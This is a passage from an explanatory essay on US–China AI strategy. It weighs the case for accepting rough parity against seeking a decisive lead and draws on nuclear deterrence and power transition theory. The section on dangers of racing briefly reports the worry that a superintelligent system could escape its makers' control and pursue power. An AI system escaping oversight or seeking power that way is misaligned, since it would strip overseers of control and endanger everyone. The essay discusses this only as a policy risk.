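# Accepting Rough AI Parity with China Instead of Pursuing a Decisive Lead

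## What accepting parity means and who argues for it

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese developers. American strategists disagree about the policy's ultimate goal. Some want the United States to get so far ahead that no rival could resist it. Others think it should settle for rough equality. Their argument draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back (a secure second strike), so neither gained much from owning more weapons than the other.

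The strongest argument for parity applies whether or not an AI lead can be decisive. If it can, the country falling behind has reason to fear for its survival, and because both countries have nuclear weapons, it can act on that fear before the lead is complete. The leader cannot be sure of finishing first, and hurrying leaves it less time to make the technology safe. If a lead cannot be decisive, racing gains a few months of advantage but creates hostility and causes both countries to neglect precautions. Either way, the United States does better to keep pace with China than to try to dominate it.

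The main weakness in the case for parity is that if a decisive lead is possible and the United States doesn't seek one, China might gain it. Anyone who recommends parity has to address this risk, and most try to do so by proposing that the United States stay at the frontier.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, so one system could do the jobs of a programmer, a tax lawyer and a logistics planner. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It could, for example, solve in a week a problem that a national laboratory had failed to solve in ten years, and do the same in most other fields. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because if AI does the research that improves AI, each generation speeds up the next. Researchers call this self-reinforcing progress an intelligence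 explosion. They disagree about whether one will happen, and much of the debate over parity stems from that disagreement.

Rough parity means that neither country is far enough ahead in AI to dictate terms to the other. If Chinese developers match each new American model within months, and no American president can use that lead to force a concession over Taiwan, the two countries are at rough parity even though the United States always leads.

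A decisive strategic advantage, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a position from which one actor can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A country would have this advantage if its AI could find and sink every enemy missile submarine, and it then forbade the enemy to build more submarines or train its own AI. A decisive lead is an AI lead large enough to produce such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind this idea from its proponents' writings. In their account, once AI systems do most AI research, the better system improves faster, so even a small gap grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that can easily neutralise an opponent, including its nuclear forces, and uses that superiority to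 stop every other AI programme.

The remaining terms come from the study of war. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack first when war seems near. If two countries have missiles that would survive a surprise attack, both can wait while officers check a radar warning. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons because the rival might. A country that can retaliate after any attack does not need to match each new enemy missile. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. For example, if the United States builds a vast data centre to defend its networks and Chinese planners cannot tell it from one meant for attack, they might build a bigger one.

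### Forecast, decision or policy

"Accepting parity" can be a forecast that China will stay close behind the United States, or catch up, whatever the United States does. Alvin Graylin makes such a forecast in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* when he calls any advantage that rests on software temporary. Accepting parity can also be a decision not to seek a decisive lead, even if one were within reach. Or it can be a U.S. policy of actively keeping the two countries level, even when the United States is pulling ahead.

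If an American company found a training method that put it two years ahead of every Chinese rival, the forecast of rough parity would have failed. A government that had merely declined to seek a decisive lead would then have to decide what to do with one. A government committed to maintaining parity would have to slow the company down, share the method or sell China the chips to catch up, and it is hard to picture a president defending any of those choices before Congress.

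Hardly anyone openly argues for accepting parity. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, comes close in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), which calls for the whole industry to publish its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. That would do much to even out capabilities, though he defends it as transparency. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way a balance could be enforced, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

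The forecast that no lead will last supports accepting parity less than it seems to. If the forecast is right, a country loses nothing by declining to seek a lead, but seeking one is not so dangerous either, except through the fears it arouses.

By accepting parity, most advocates mean deciding not to pursue a decisive lead. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, recommends "staying even in AI progress". His strategy combines continued investment in AI with restraint, intelligence-gathering and resilience. He wants the United States never to fall decisively behind but sets no upper limit on its progress, so his advice is compatible with American companies building the best models in the world. Under his strategy, the United States would give up the threat to attack Chinese AI projects and any use of AI that looked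 like an attempt to subjugate other countries.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen reach a similar conclusion in *AI and Grand Strategy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue for restraint, a school of foreign policy which holds that the United States' position and nuclear weapons already make it safe. On this view, a gap between American and Chinese AI matters only if it grows large enough to undermine that safety. Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, and they favour permissive regulation at home so that its companies can grow. Their version of restraint would not slow AI down. It also depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work, and believers in a decisive lead deny that it will.

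In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want an American AI industry that an adversary cannot easily disrupt, defences against whatever AI-enabled forces that adversary acquires, and leaders who still have options when advanced AI arrives. They say outright that they offer no plan for winning the race or slowing it.

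If the United States aims not to fall behind but sets no limit on its lead, Beijing cannot easily tell that aim from an attempt to win, because for some years both involve building the same data centres. Mazarr proposes formal pledges not to attack the other side's AI programme, openness about American intentions and visible restraint in using new capabilities. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Even if the two governments trusted each other more, a pledge about how to use a lead would bind only as long as the leading country chose to honour it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength.

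### Those who want a lead

The best-known case for a decisive lead is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that if an intelligence explosion followed, a lead of months might settle the contest, and the military advantage would hold even against a nuclear deterrent. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, his plan is for the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety rules.

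Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the recommendation as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in America.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants a lead for somewhat different reasons. In late 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share in the benefits of AI as the carrot. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was arguing that the democracies should hold as large a lead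 as possible and use it to slow down. He has not always favoured competing with China. Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review that in 2017 Amodei warned of a US-China race as a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Aschenbrenner also wanted a "healthy lead", partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety. The two men's plans differ mostly in what happens once the United States has that lead. Until then, both require it to scale up AI quickly and stay ahead, so a Chinese official would have trouble distinguishing them.

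### Those who do not

Triolo thinks the main danger is the belief in a decisive advantage itself. As companies approach AGI, nobody will know exactly how close anyone is, and that uncertainty might lead either government to consider attacking the other's data centres. Chinese leaders might also take action against Taiwan that they would not otherwise have considered if they saw American companies nearing AGI with chips made there. He asks for a standing US-China channel on AGI, Chinese participation in international safety testing, and looser controls on chips that run finished models. He predicts flatly that neither country will let the other reach AGI first without responding, but he gives little evidence for this. He and Graylin have also written on this subject together, so their opinions are not independent.

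Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject both pursuing a lead and accepting parity. In *The Manhattan Trap* they argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the more decisive the advantage it promises, the more reason a rival has to attack before someone gains it, and the less willing anyone will be to pause for safety. They want the two powers to agree not to build superintelligence at all. They are not reassured by parity between two countries that are both building it, because a system that escapes its makers' control is equally dangerous whichever country was ahead. Their proposal would also require the most demanding inspections. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and monitoring large data centres would then no longer be enough.

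### Graylin's case against the decisive advantage

Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, disputes three assumptions behind the decisive-advantage thesis. The first is that the AI race has a finish line. He sees none, because AI develops continuously and along many dimensions, and he notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The second is that chip controls hold rivals back. He estimates, without citing a source, that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were getting tighter. The third is that the winner takes all. By his account, the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

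A decisive lead also requires armed forces that can put a new model to use quickly. The American military can take more than twelve months to approve an AI system for national-security work. Graylin cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. At that pace, a lead of a few months would end before the military had approved the model behind it.

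This last point is the strongest of the four because it does not depend on whose model scores higher this spring. A government that believed it had superintelligence would probably waive its own paperwork, but Graylin says it would still have to either use an untested system in an all-out first strike, provoking a Chinese response that would devastate both sides, or let its advantage fade within weeks or months.

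The rest of his evidence comes from years in which people directed most AI research, a limit he does not discuss. Believers in a decisive lead expect imitation to stop working when AI takes over that research, so quick imitation in 2025 is weak evidence against them. The nuclear comparison is also weak evidence, because the United States let its monopoly lapse without using it to stop the Soviet programme, while these believers expect the winner to stop rival programmes.

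Graylin also compares the contest to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. He sees America chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares by putting useful AI into factories, hospitals and foreign markets. The comparison assumes that no country can reach superintelligence alone, but Aschenbrenner argues that one can. Graylin's point about hares doesn't depend on that assumption. If American companies and officials fixate on a threshold that never arrives, they may fall behind in putting ordinary AI to work.

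### Three dangers of racing

Unlike Graylin, Rendall and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. They still reject the race, because a country that races risks being overtaken, causing a war, and losing control of the AI.

Rendall and colleagues argue only briefly that the United States could be overtaken, since at most one country can win and it need not be the United States. This seems to conflict with their claim that China does not yet appear to be racing. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence. The two claims fit together if talk of a race provokes China, which may start racing if it hears often enough that a race is on,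 and may then win. The argument relies on what Chinese officials and companies say and do in public, as they partly acknowledge, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

They describe several ways AI could lead to war. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Inspectors can count bombers, but AI capability is hard to measure, so two governments can judge the same systems differently and go to war each expecting to win. A government may also launch a preventive attack if it thinks its rival will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles.

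Rendall and his colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own warning. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over an apparently harmless activity. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But Rendall and his colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be most likely to do so again if its rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

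They worry most that nobody will control the winning system. Racing leaves less time, less money and fewer researchers for solving the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also encourages secrecy between people who would need to share what they learn. They borrow Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to argue that officials who think losing to a rival is worse than catastrophe might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

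They apply the same considerations to Aschenbrenner's plan. It works only if China does not attack before America reaches superintelligence, and only if Chinese leaders then give way or the United States can disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly might also end up under the control of a dictator at home.

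Even if all of this is true, it does not make a case for parity. The prospect of being overtaken is a reason to keep up, and the risk of war is a reason not to frighten a nuclear-armed rival. The risk of losing control is a reason not to hurry, but two evenly matched competitors can hurry as recklessly as a leader and a laggard. Rendall and his co-authors recommend safety research, by each country alone and by both together, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They cite as a precedent the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

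### What the two governments say

As of late November 2026, neither government had accepted parity in any of these senses. On 19 November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. Trump has also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, which sounds like a plan to maintain a gap (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the policy as competing for supremacy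 while working together on the risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The main instruments for that cooperation are a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose creation was reported in September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

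President Xi publicly calls for cooperation on AI. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should jointly prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also speaks of a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear policy, but he applies it to the whole relationship, including trade, and it doesn't commit China to any particular level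 of AI. Meanwhile, his commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

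## How mutual vulnerability works between nuclear powers

In nuclear policy, "strategic stability" means that neither side can gain by striking first, and both know it. American strategists developed this reasoning in the late 1950s, when most US nuclear striking power consisted of bombers based at a few dozen airfields. People who want to accept parity in AI rely on the same reasoning, but it supports their position less directly than many of them assume.

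### How fear alone can start a war

The economist Thomas Schelling suspected that fear of a surprise attack could lead two nuclear powers into a war neither wanted. Similarly, when a householder with a gun finds an armed burglar downstairs, both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such a war could start even if both sides calculated correctly.

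The version in Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980) gives each side a score of 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone scores h, a number below 1, and its victim scores −h. Peace is worth most to both, so neither has a reason to attack. Schelling then supposes that each side has some known probability P of attacking anyway, through madness, a mistake or a preference for war that the scores leave out. A side that waits can expect (1 − P) − hP, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

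P < 1 − h

The better a surprise attack works, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (h = 0.5), neither side chooses to attack until one of them is 50 percent likely to attack by mistake. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a 10 percent risk is enough to start a war. Nobody can measure h for a real pair of countries, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on its exact value.

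Schelling asked whether two sides' fears of attack would feed on each other, and found that they don't when both sides calculate. If the basic odds give either side enough reason to attack, both attack at once. Otherwise, neither does. He got a gradual spiral only by assuming that the men on the stairs shoot from nervousness, so that each one's fright raises the other's.

In the model, an advantage can also hurt the side that has it. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally, the other has a 20 percent chance, and h is 0.5. The steadier side now does best by striking first, its rival knows this, and both end up with nothing. If the steadier side could not attack by surprise, it would wait, and both would do better. Schelling concludes that a country in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning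 system. He compares it to a business partner who buys the other partner a padlock for the vault they share.

### Counting what survives

Schelling's h depends mostly on how much of the victim's force would survive to strike back. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, thought his contemporaries were much too relaxed about this. They commonly assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs deterred each other automatically. The commentator Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, it would be folly for the Russians to attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so large an attack, even if the ten were kept at separate bases in shelters strong enough to stand at the edge of a bomb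 crater.

Survival was only one of six hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A weapon that fails at any one of these does not deter. Submarines, for instance, are hard to find, but in 1958 it was also hard to get orders to them.

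Suppose a country has 200 warheads and its rival's first strike would destroy 90 percent of them, leaving 20. The rival then spends ten years improving its missiles until they can destroy 95 percent. That still leaves ten warheads, enough to destroy ten cities if they get through, and it is hard to think of a dispute between great powers worth ten cities. The rival has halved the retaliation it faces but gained almost no usable advantage. The table continues the calculation, assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

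| Share destroyed | Average number left of 200 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 98% | 4 | about 1 in 57 |
| 99% | 2 | about 1 in 7 |
| 99.5% | 1 | more than 1 in 3 |

Nuclear superiority brings little advantage until it becomes extreme, when the advantage grows sharply. At that point, a reckless leader might strike first for a one-in-three chance of escaping all retaliation. The weaker country can also calculate this risk. It will be tempted to fire on the first warning, or to let junior officers fire without orders, because it expects to lose everything if it waits. The stronger country sees this and has a new reason to strike before the weaker one panics. Schelling describes how each side's fear of attack can increase the other's incentive to strike first. Wohlstetter compares two countries that can disarm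 each other to opponents in a Western gun duel, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of survival.

Assuming that warheads fail independently makes the defender's force look safer than it is. One discovery, such as a way to track submarines or jam the order to fire, could disable most of the force at once, and 200 warheads would then be no safer than 20.

### Why equal numbers are not enough

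Mutual vulnerability and parity can each exist without the other. Two countries with a thousand missiles each, all standing in the open, have perfect parity, but whichever fires first may win. Schelling's test is whether each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving.

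Schelling also showed that equal forces can be more or less stable depending on their size. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, because it must aim two missiles at each target. If it starts with 800, the enemy must fire more than 2,400. An agreement to cut both arsenals from 800 to 200 would therefore preserve parity but make a first strike much easier. Schelling called this a greatly simplified picture, and it assumes one warhead per missile. Once a single missile could carry several warheads and aim each at a different silo, an attacker could expect to destroy more missiles than it fired, so large equal forces gave less protection against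 a first strike than in his example.

This reasoning reverses some ordinary judgements about weapons. An accurate missile built to destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to fire first, while an inaccurate bomb that can only kill civilians does not. Schelling thought Americans should welcome missile submarines on both sides, because a Soviet Union confident that it could retaliate would have less reason to shoot early. The US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviets discovered a method, but he suggested that it might also hope not to find any.

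China is the best test of whether a much smaller nuclear force can be enough to deter a larger one. It tested its first bomb in 1964, and from the early 1980s into the 2000s it had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States. They stood in silos and took a long time to fuel. The United States had thousands of warheads and might have destroyed all twenty missiles if everything went well, but no general could have guaranteed that, and a single surviving missile could have destroyed Los Angeles. *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's general rule that if no state can be confident of disarming another, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

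The Chinese case is weaker evidence than it looks, because for much of that time China and the United States were informal partners against the Soviet Union, and Washington had little reason to attack. In 1969, when China's force was even newer and weaker, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviets never struck, but the question suggests that a small, exposed arsenal can attract an attack as well as deter one. Wohlstetter had warned that smaller nuclear powers would find a real deterrent expensive and hard to keep.

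For decades China could have built many more nuclear missiles but did not, so its leaders presumably thought they had enough. They have since changed their minds, and the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile at about 600 warheads in 2024. A common explanation is that China is responding to American missile defences and more accurate American weapons. If that is right, China is trying to make sure it could still retaliate after an attack, but an attempt to match the American arsenal would look similar for some years.

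China's security did not come from matching the American arsenal, a point that arguments for AI parity tend to miss. Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, either country might be unable to hurt the other after being attacked or falling behind. Without a secure means of retaliation, the two countries would be in a position similar to having nuclear missiles exposed to a first strike.

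### Making the threat believable

It is not obvious why anyone would believe a country's threat to retaliate with a secure second strike. Retaliating will not bring back cities the country has already lost, and if it has lost only a province or an ally, retaliating will lead to the loss of its cities too.

Schelling argued that leaders can make a threat by doing something that might lead to all-out war, without promising to start one. Nobody fully controls a crisis between nuclear powers, because radars fail and officers misread orders. A government that would never choose to destroy itself might still accept a one-in-twenty chance of it, and its opponent would face the same chance. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." The weaker side can use it too, since a country with fifty warheads can endanger both sides about as easily as one with five thousand.

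Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, built these ideas into a theory of world politics in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The theory starts from the superpowers' ability to destroy each other even after suffering a first strike. Jervis insisted that this was a physical fact and not a policy, because no choice of targets or doctrine could change it. He predicted that it would lead to peace between the superpowers, rare crises, little hard bargaining and a status quo that was easy to maintain. He also expected the balance of weapons to have little effect on political outcomes. Thirty years later, Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* gathered several scholars' reassessments of the book and a reply from Jervis.

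Under the theory, mutual vulnerability is less certain to prevent smaller wars. If both sides are sure that a conflict will never go nuclear, they may feel free to fight a conventional one, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Jervis accepted the logic but denied that anyone could be that sure. Charles Glaser, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, thinks Jervis took this too far and that conventional strength matters more than he allowed, which is a large qualification to the theory for a country trying to defend Taiwan.

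### From superiority to sufficiency

In the 1950s the United States countered Soviet armies by threatening massive nuclear retaliation, which made sense while only one side could carry it out. The threat became harder to believe as Soviet bombers and missiles came within reach of American cities. Wohlstetter's analysis left open what to do instead. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's preface to his essay, concluded from it that a deterrent had to be "overwhelming — not marginal", so that enough would remain after a first strike. But a country can also keep enough by hiding and hardening a modest force. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (1960), Schelling reported that thinking about arms control had changed widely in about a year, largely because of attention to surprise attack.

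Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, turned the idea into a budget rule. By the late 1960s, his standard was that American forces, after absorbing a Soviet attack, could still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. More weapons beyond that point added little, since they would only be aimed at the same cities. In 1969 President Nixon told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity". Sufficiency depended on what American forces could do, regardless of the size of the Soviet arsenal.

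The same reasoning led Washington to accept limits on missile defence, which many people then and since have found perverse. A defence that stops 80 percent of incoming warheads would still let through 400 from a first strike of 2,000, enough to destroy the country. But if its owner struck first and the rival had only ten warheads left to fire back, it would let through two. Such a defence may therefore be very useful to an aggressor even though it would barely help a victim, and a rival has to assume the worst about why anyone would build one. McNamara also thought the other side would respond by adding warheads. Lawrence Freedman, in Gavin's roundtable, describes how missiles with several warheads seemed likely to overwhelm any defence.

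Schelling pointed out that a missile defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a discouraging prospect, but that one able to protect a large part of the retaliatory force, such as missiles in silos, might be more than enough for deterrence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 roughly followed this logic. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to build small defences around a missile field and the capital, but forbade them to defend their whole territory, which left most of their populations exposed by agreement.

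American leaders never liked mutual vulnerability. Nina Tannenwald writes in the roundtable that Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, whatever term he used in public. His adviser Henry Kissinger suspected in 1969 that the size of the Soviet retaliatory force would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Ronald Reagan tried to escape vulnerability with a space-based missile shield, and George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States accepted vulnerability because it saw no affordable way out, and it reconsidered whenever technology seemed to offer one.

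### Why the competition never stopped

If Jervis was right, both superpowers should have built modest, well-protected forces and stopped. Instead, each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, as Glaser notes in the roundtable. American planners also kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet weapons before launch. Two groups of critics think there were better reasons for this than the theory allows.

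Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that the Cold War balance was more delicate than Jervis believed. Parity in numbers hid an American lead in quality. Austin Long, who has written with Green, says in the roundtable that arms control capped the number of strategic weapons but left technology open, and that the Soviet Union could compete only in numbers. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, complained that small children in America played with computers while his defence ministry did not have one in every office. A treaty on numbers therefore suited the United States, which still wanted an advantage.

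Long describes Soviet fears about shared points of failure, which the table leaves out. An adviser to the Soviet defence ministry calculated in the 1980s that its land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, but the ministry thought it needed to hit 200. American intelligence later judged that a Soviet force of over 7,000 strategic weapons had been "highly vulnerable" to an attack without warning. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters where American sensors could find them. Only the general secretary could authorise a launch, and it was unclear who could do so if he died. This uncertainty alarmed Soviet officers after Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982, and it was one reason for the semi-automatic "dead hand" system.

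Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that advances such as better accuracy and sensing are making nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy, so no country can build a secure force once and then relax. But countries with considerable resources can still keep their forces survivable, "albeit with considerable cost and effort", as Glaser quotes them in the roundtable. On their view, mutual vulnerability can last, but only if both sides keep working to maintain it.

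Glaser gives several reasons why a defender trying to preserve its ability to retaliate usually has the advantage over an attacker trying to destroy it. Thermonuclear weapons are enormously destructive and, for a superpower, fairly cheap. A society depends on between a few dozen and a few hundred critical places, so an attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon aimed at them. The defender can build more weapons or put them on trucks and submarines. Glaser also disputes that states must exploit every chance to disarm a rival. A country can instead spend its money protecting its own ability to retaliate, and it may be safer if it leaves its rival's alone.

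In his reply, Jervis conceded that he had paid too little attention to technology, had wrongly assumed that Soviet submarines were invulnerable, and had underestimated how strongly American leaders hoped to escape mutual destruction. A president who might have to fight a nuclear war felt bound to prepare for the least bad version of it, even if a professor could call superiority pointless. Jervis still denied that any of this had changed how the superpowers treated each other. In bargaining and in crises, leaders on both sides acted as if all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster. Reagan, who had wanted to escape vulnerability, joined Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

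The reply supports about half of the theory. Crisis stability seems to have held, because uncertainty made both sides careful. The Soviet planner feared that only 80 targets would be hit, but to an American president 80 hits would have meant the end of the country. Arms-race stability did not hold, because the planner couldn't rely on American caution and asked for more missiles, as did his American counterpart. The evidence on crises is also incomplete. Jervis thought it possible that belief in American superiority had encouraged the Reagan administration's military provocations, and many of the documents that could settle the matter remain secret. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev, feared that the Americans might soon be ready for "the fatal step".

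The United States and the Soviet Union are also only one case, and they avoided war partly for reasons other than nuclear weapons. Statistical studies of nuclear superiority cover more cases, but the nuclear balance is hard to measure.

### What the mechanism needs

A nuclear power's retaliatory forces have to survive a first strike, and so do the people who order them to fire and the radio links that carry those orders. A larger arsenal helps only to the extent that more of it survives. Among the proposals for AI, Frelinger and Mueller's plan for an industry that is hard to disrupt comes closest to this Cold War emphasis on survival.

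The other side also has to know that it cannot win. Schelling thought it could be more important to reassure an enemy about surprise attack than to keep him guessing. Missile submarines have the right mixture of openness and secrecy, because their existence and rough armament are public while their locations are secret. That mixture may be harder to arrange for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and notes a common objection to such comparisons, that AI is digital and difficult to detect.

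Mutual vulnerability lasts only if technology changes slowly enough for the threatened side to respond. Wohlstetter thought nuclear technology was moving with "fantastic speed", but he also observed that the American bomber force changed more slowly than people realised, and that its composition for the early 1960s was already largely settled. A country that saw its rival developing a new missile usually had years to dig deeper silos or build more submarines. Glaser's confidence in retaliation rests on the assumption that each superpower will answer the other's improvements. If one of them could go from 90 to 100 percent in a few months, the other might have time only to attack or give in.

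Lastly, the damage has to be close to certain. Wohlstetter warned that a government might expect to recover from even terrible losses, since the Soviet Union had recovered after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Large numbers of thermonuclear weapons made recovery much harder to hope for, and governments needed no technical breakthrough to understand what these weapons would do to Moscow or New York. The superpowers became more willing to limit nuclear technology after reaching this point. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two were mutually vulnerable. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

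## Whether equally matched states fight less

Political scientists have also asked whether equally strong countries fight less than unequal ones. This is a simpler question than Schelling's about the superpowers, because most rivals in history had no nuclear weapons. If equals do fight less, parity in AI might help keep the peace even if AI has no equivalent of the missile submarine. Most of the statistical evidence suggests that equals fight more. But the most striking results concern cases where one country is overtaking the other, and two countries can stay level for years without that happening.

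### Two theories

In balance-of-power theory, states have to protect themselves because there is no world government. A country much stronger than its neighbours can take what it likes from them, so they arm or form alliances until it can no longer expect to win a war. The course text *The Balance of Power and War* gives the usual conclusion that parity makes peace more likely.

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that equally matched states are more likely to fight. In his power transition theory, the strongest state arranges trade, borders and alliances to suit itself and its friends. Weaker states that dislike the arrangement cannot change it, and the strongest state has no need to fight them. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level, because the challenger can then hope to win and the leader can still hope to stop it. Germany had caught up with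 Britain by the time they went to war in 1914. The United States had overtaken Britain some decades earlier without a war, and Organski's followers say this was because Americans were fairly content with the international order Britain had built.

The theories disagree about what leaders do with an even chance of victory. Suppose a challenger holds 20 percent of what is in dispute, and its losses in a war would equal 10 percent of the total value. With one chance in four of winning everything, it can expect 25 − 10 = 15 percent from a war, so it keeps the peace. With an even chance, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 percent, so it fights. A challenger that already held 45 percent would keep the peace even with an even chance. Parity is dangerous in this example only because the challenger holds much less than it could expect to gain by fighting. If its losses would exceed the value of everything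 in dispute, as they presumably would in a nuclear war, even certain victory would not make war worthwhile.

### Counting wars

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler compared pairs of leading great powers over periods of about twenty years, from the 1860s to the 1970s. They measured power by gross national product and called two countries equal if the weaker had at least four-fifths of the stronger's output.

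| Relation between the two countries | Pairs | Pairs that fought a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

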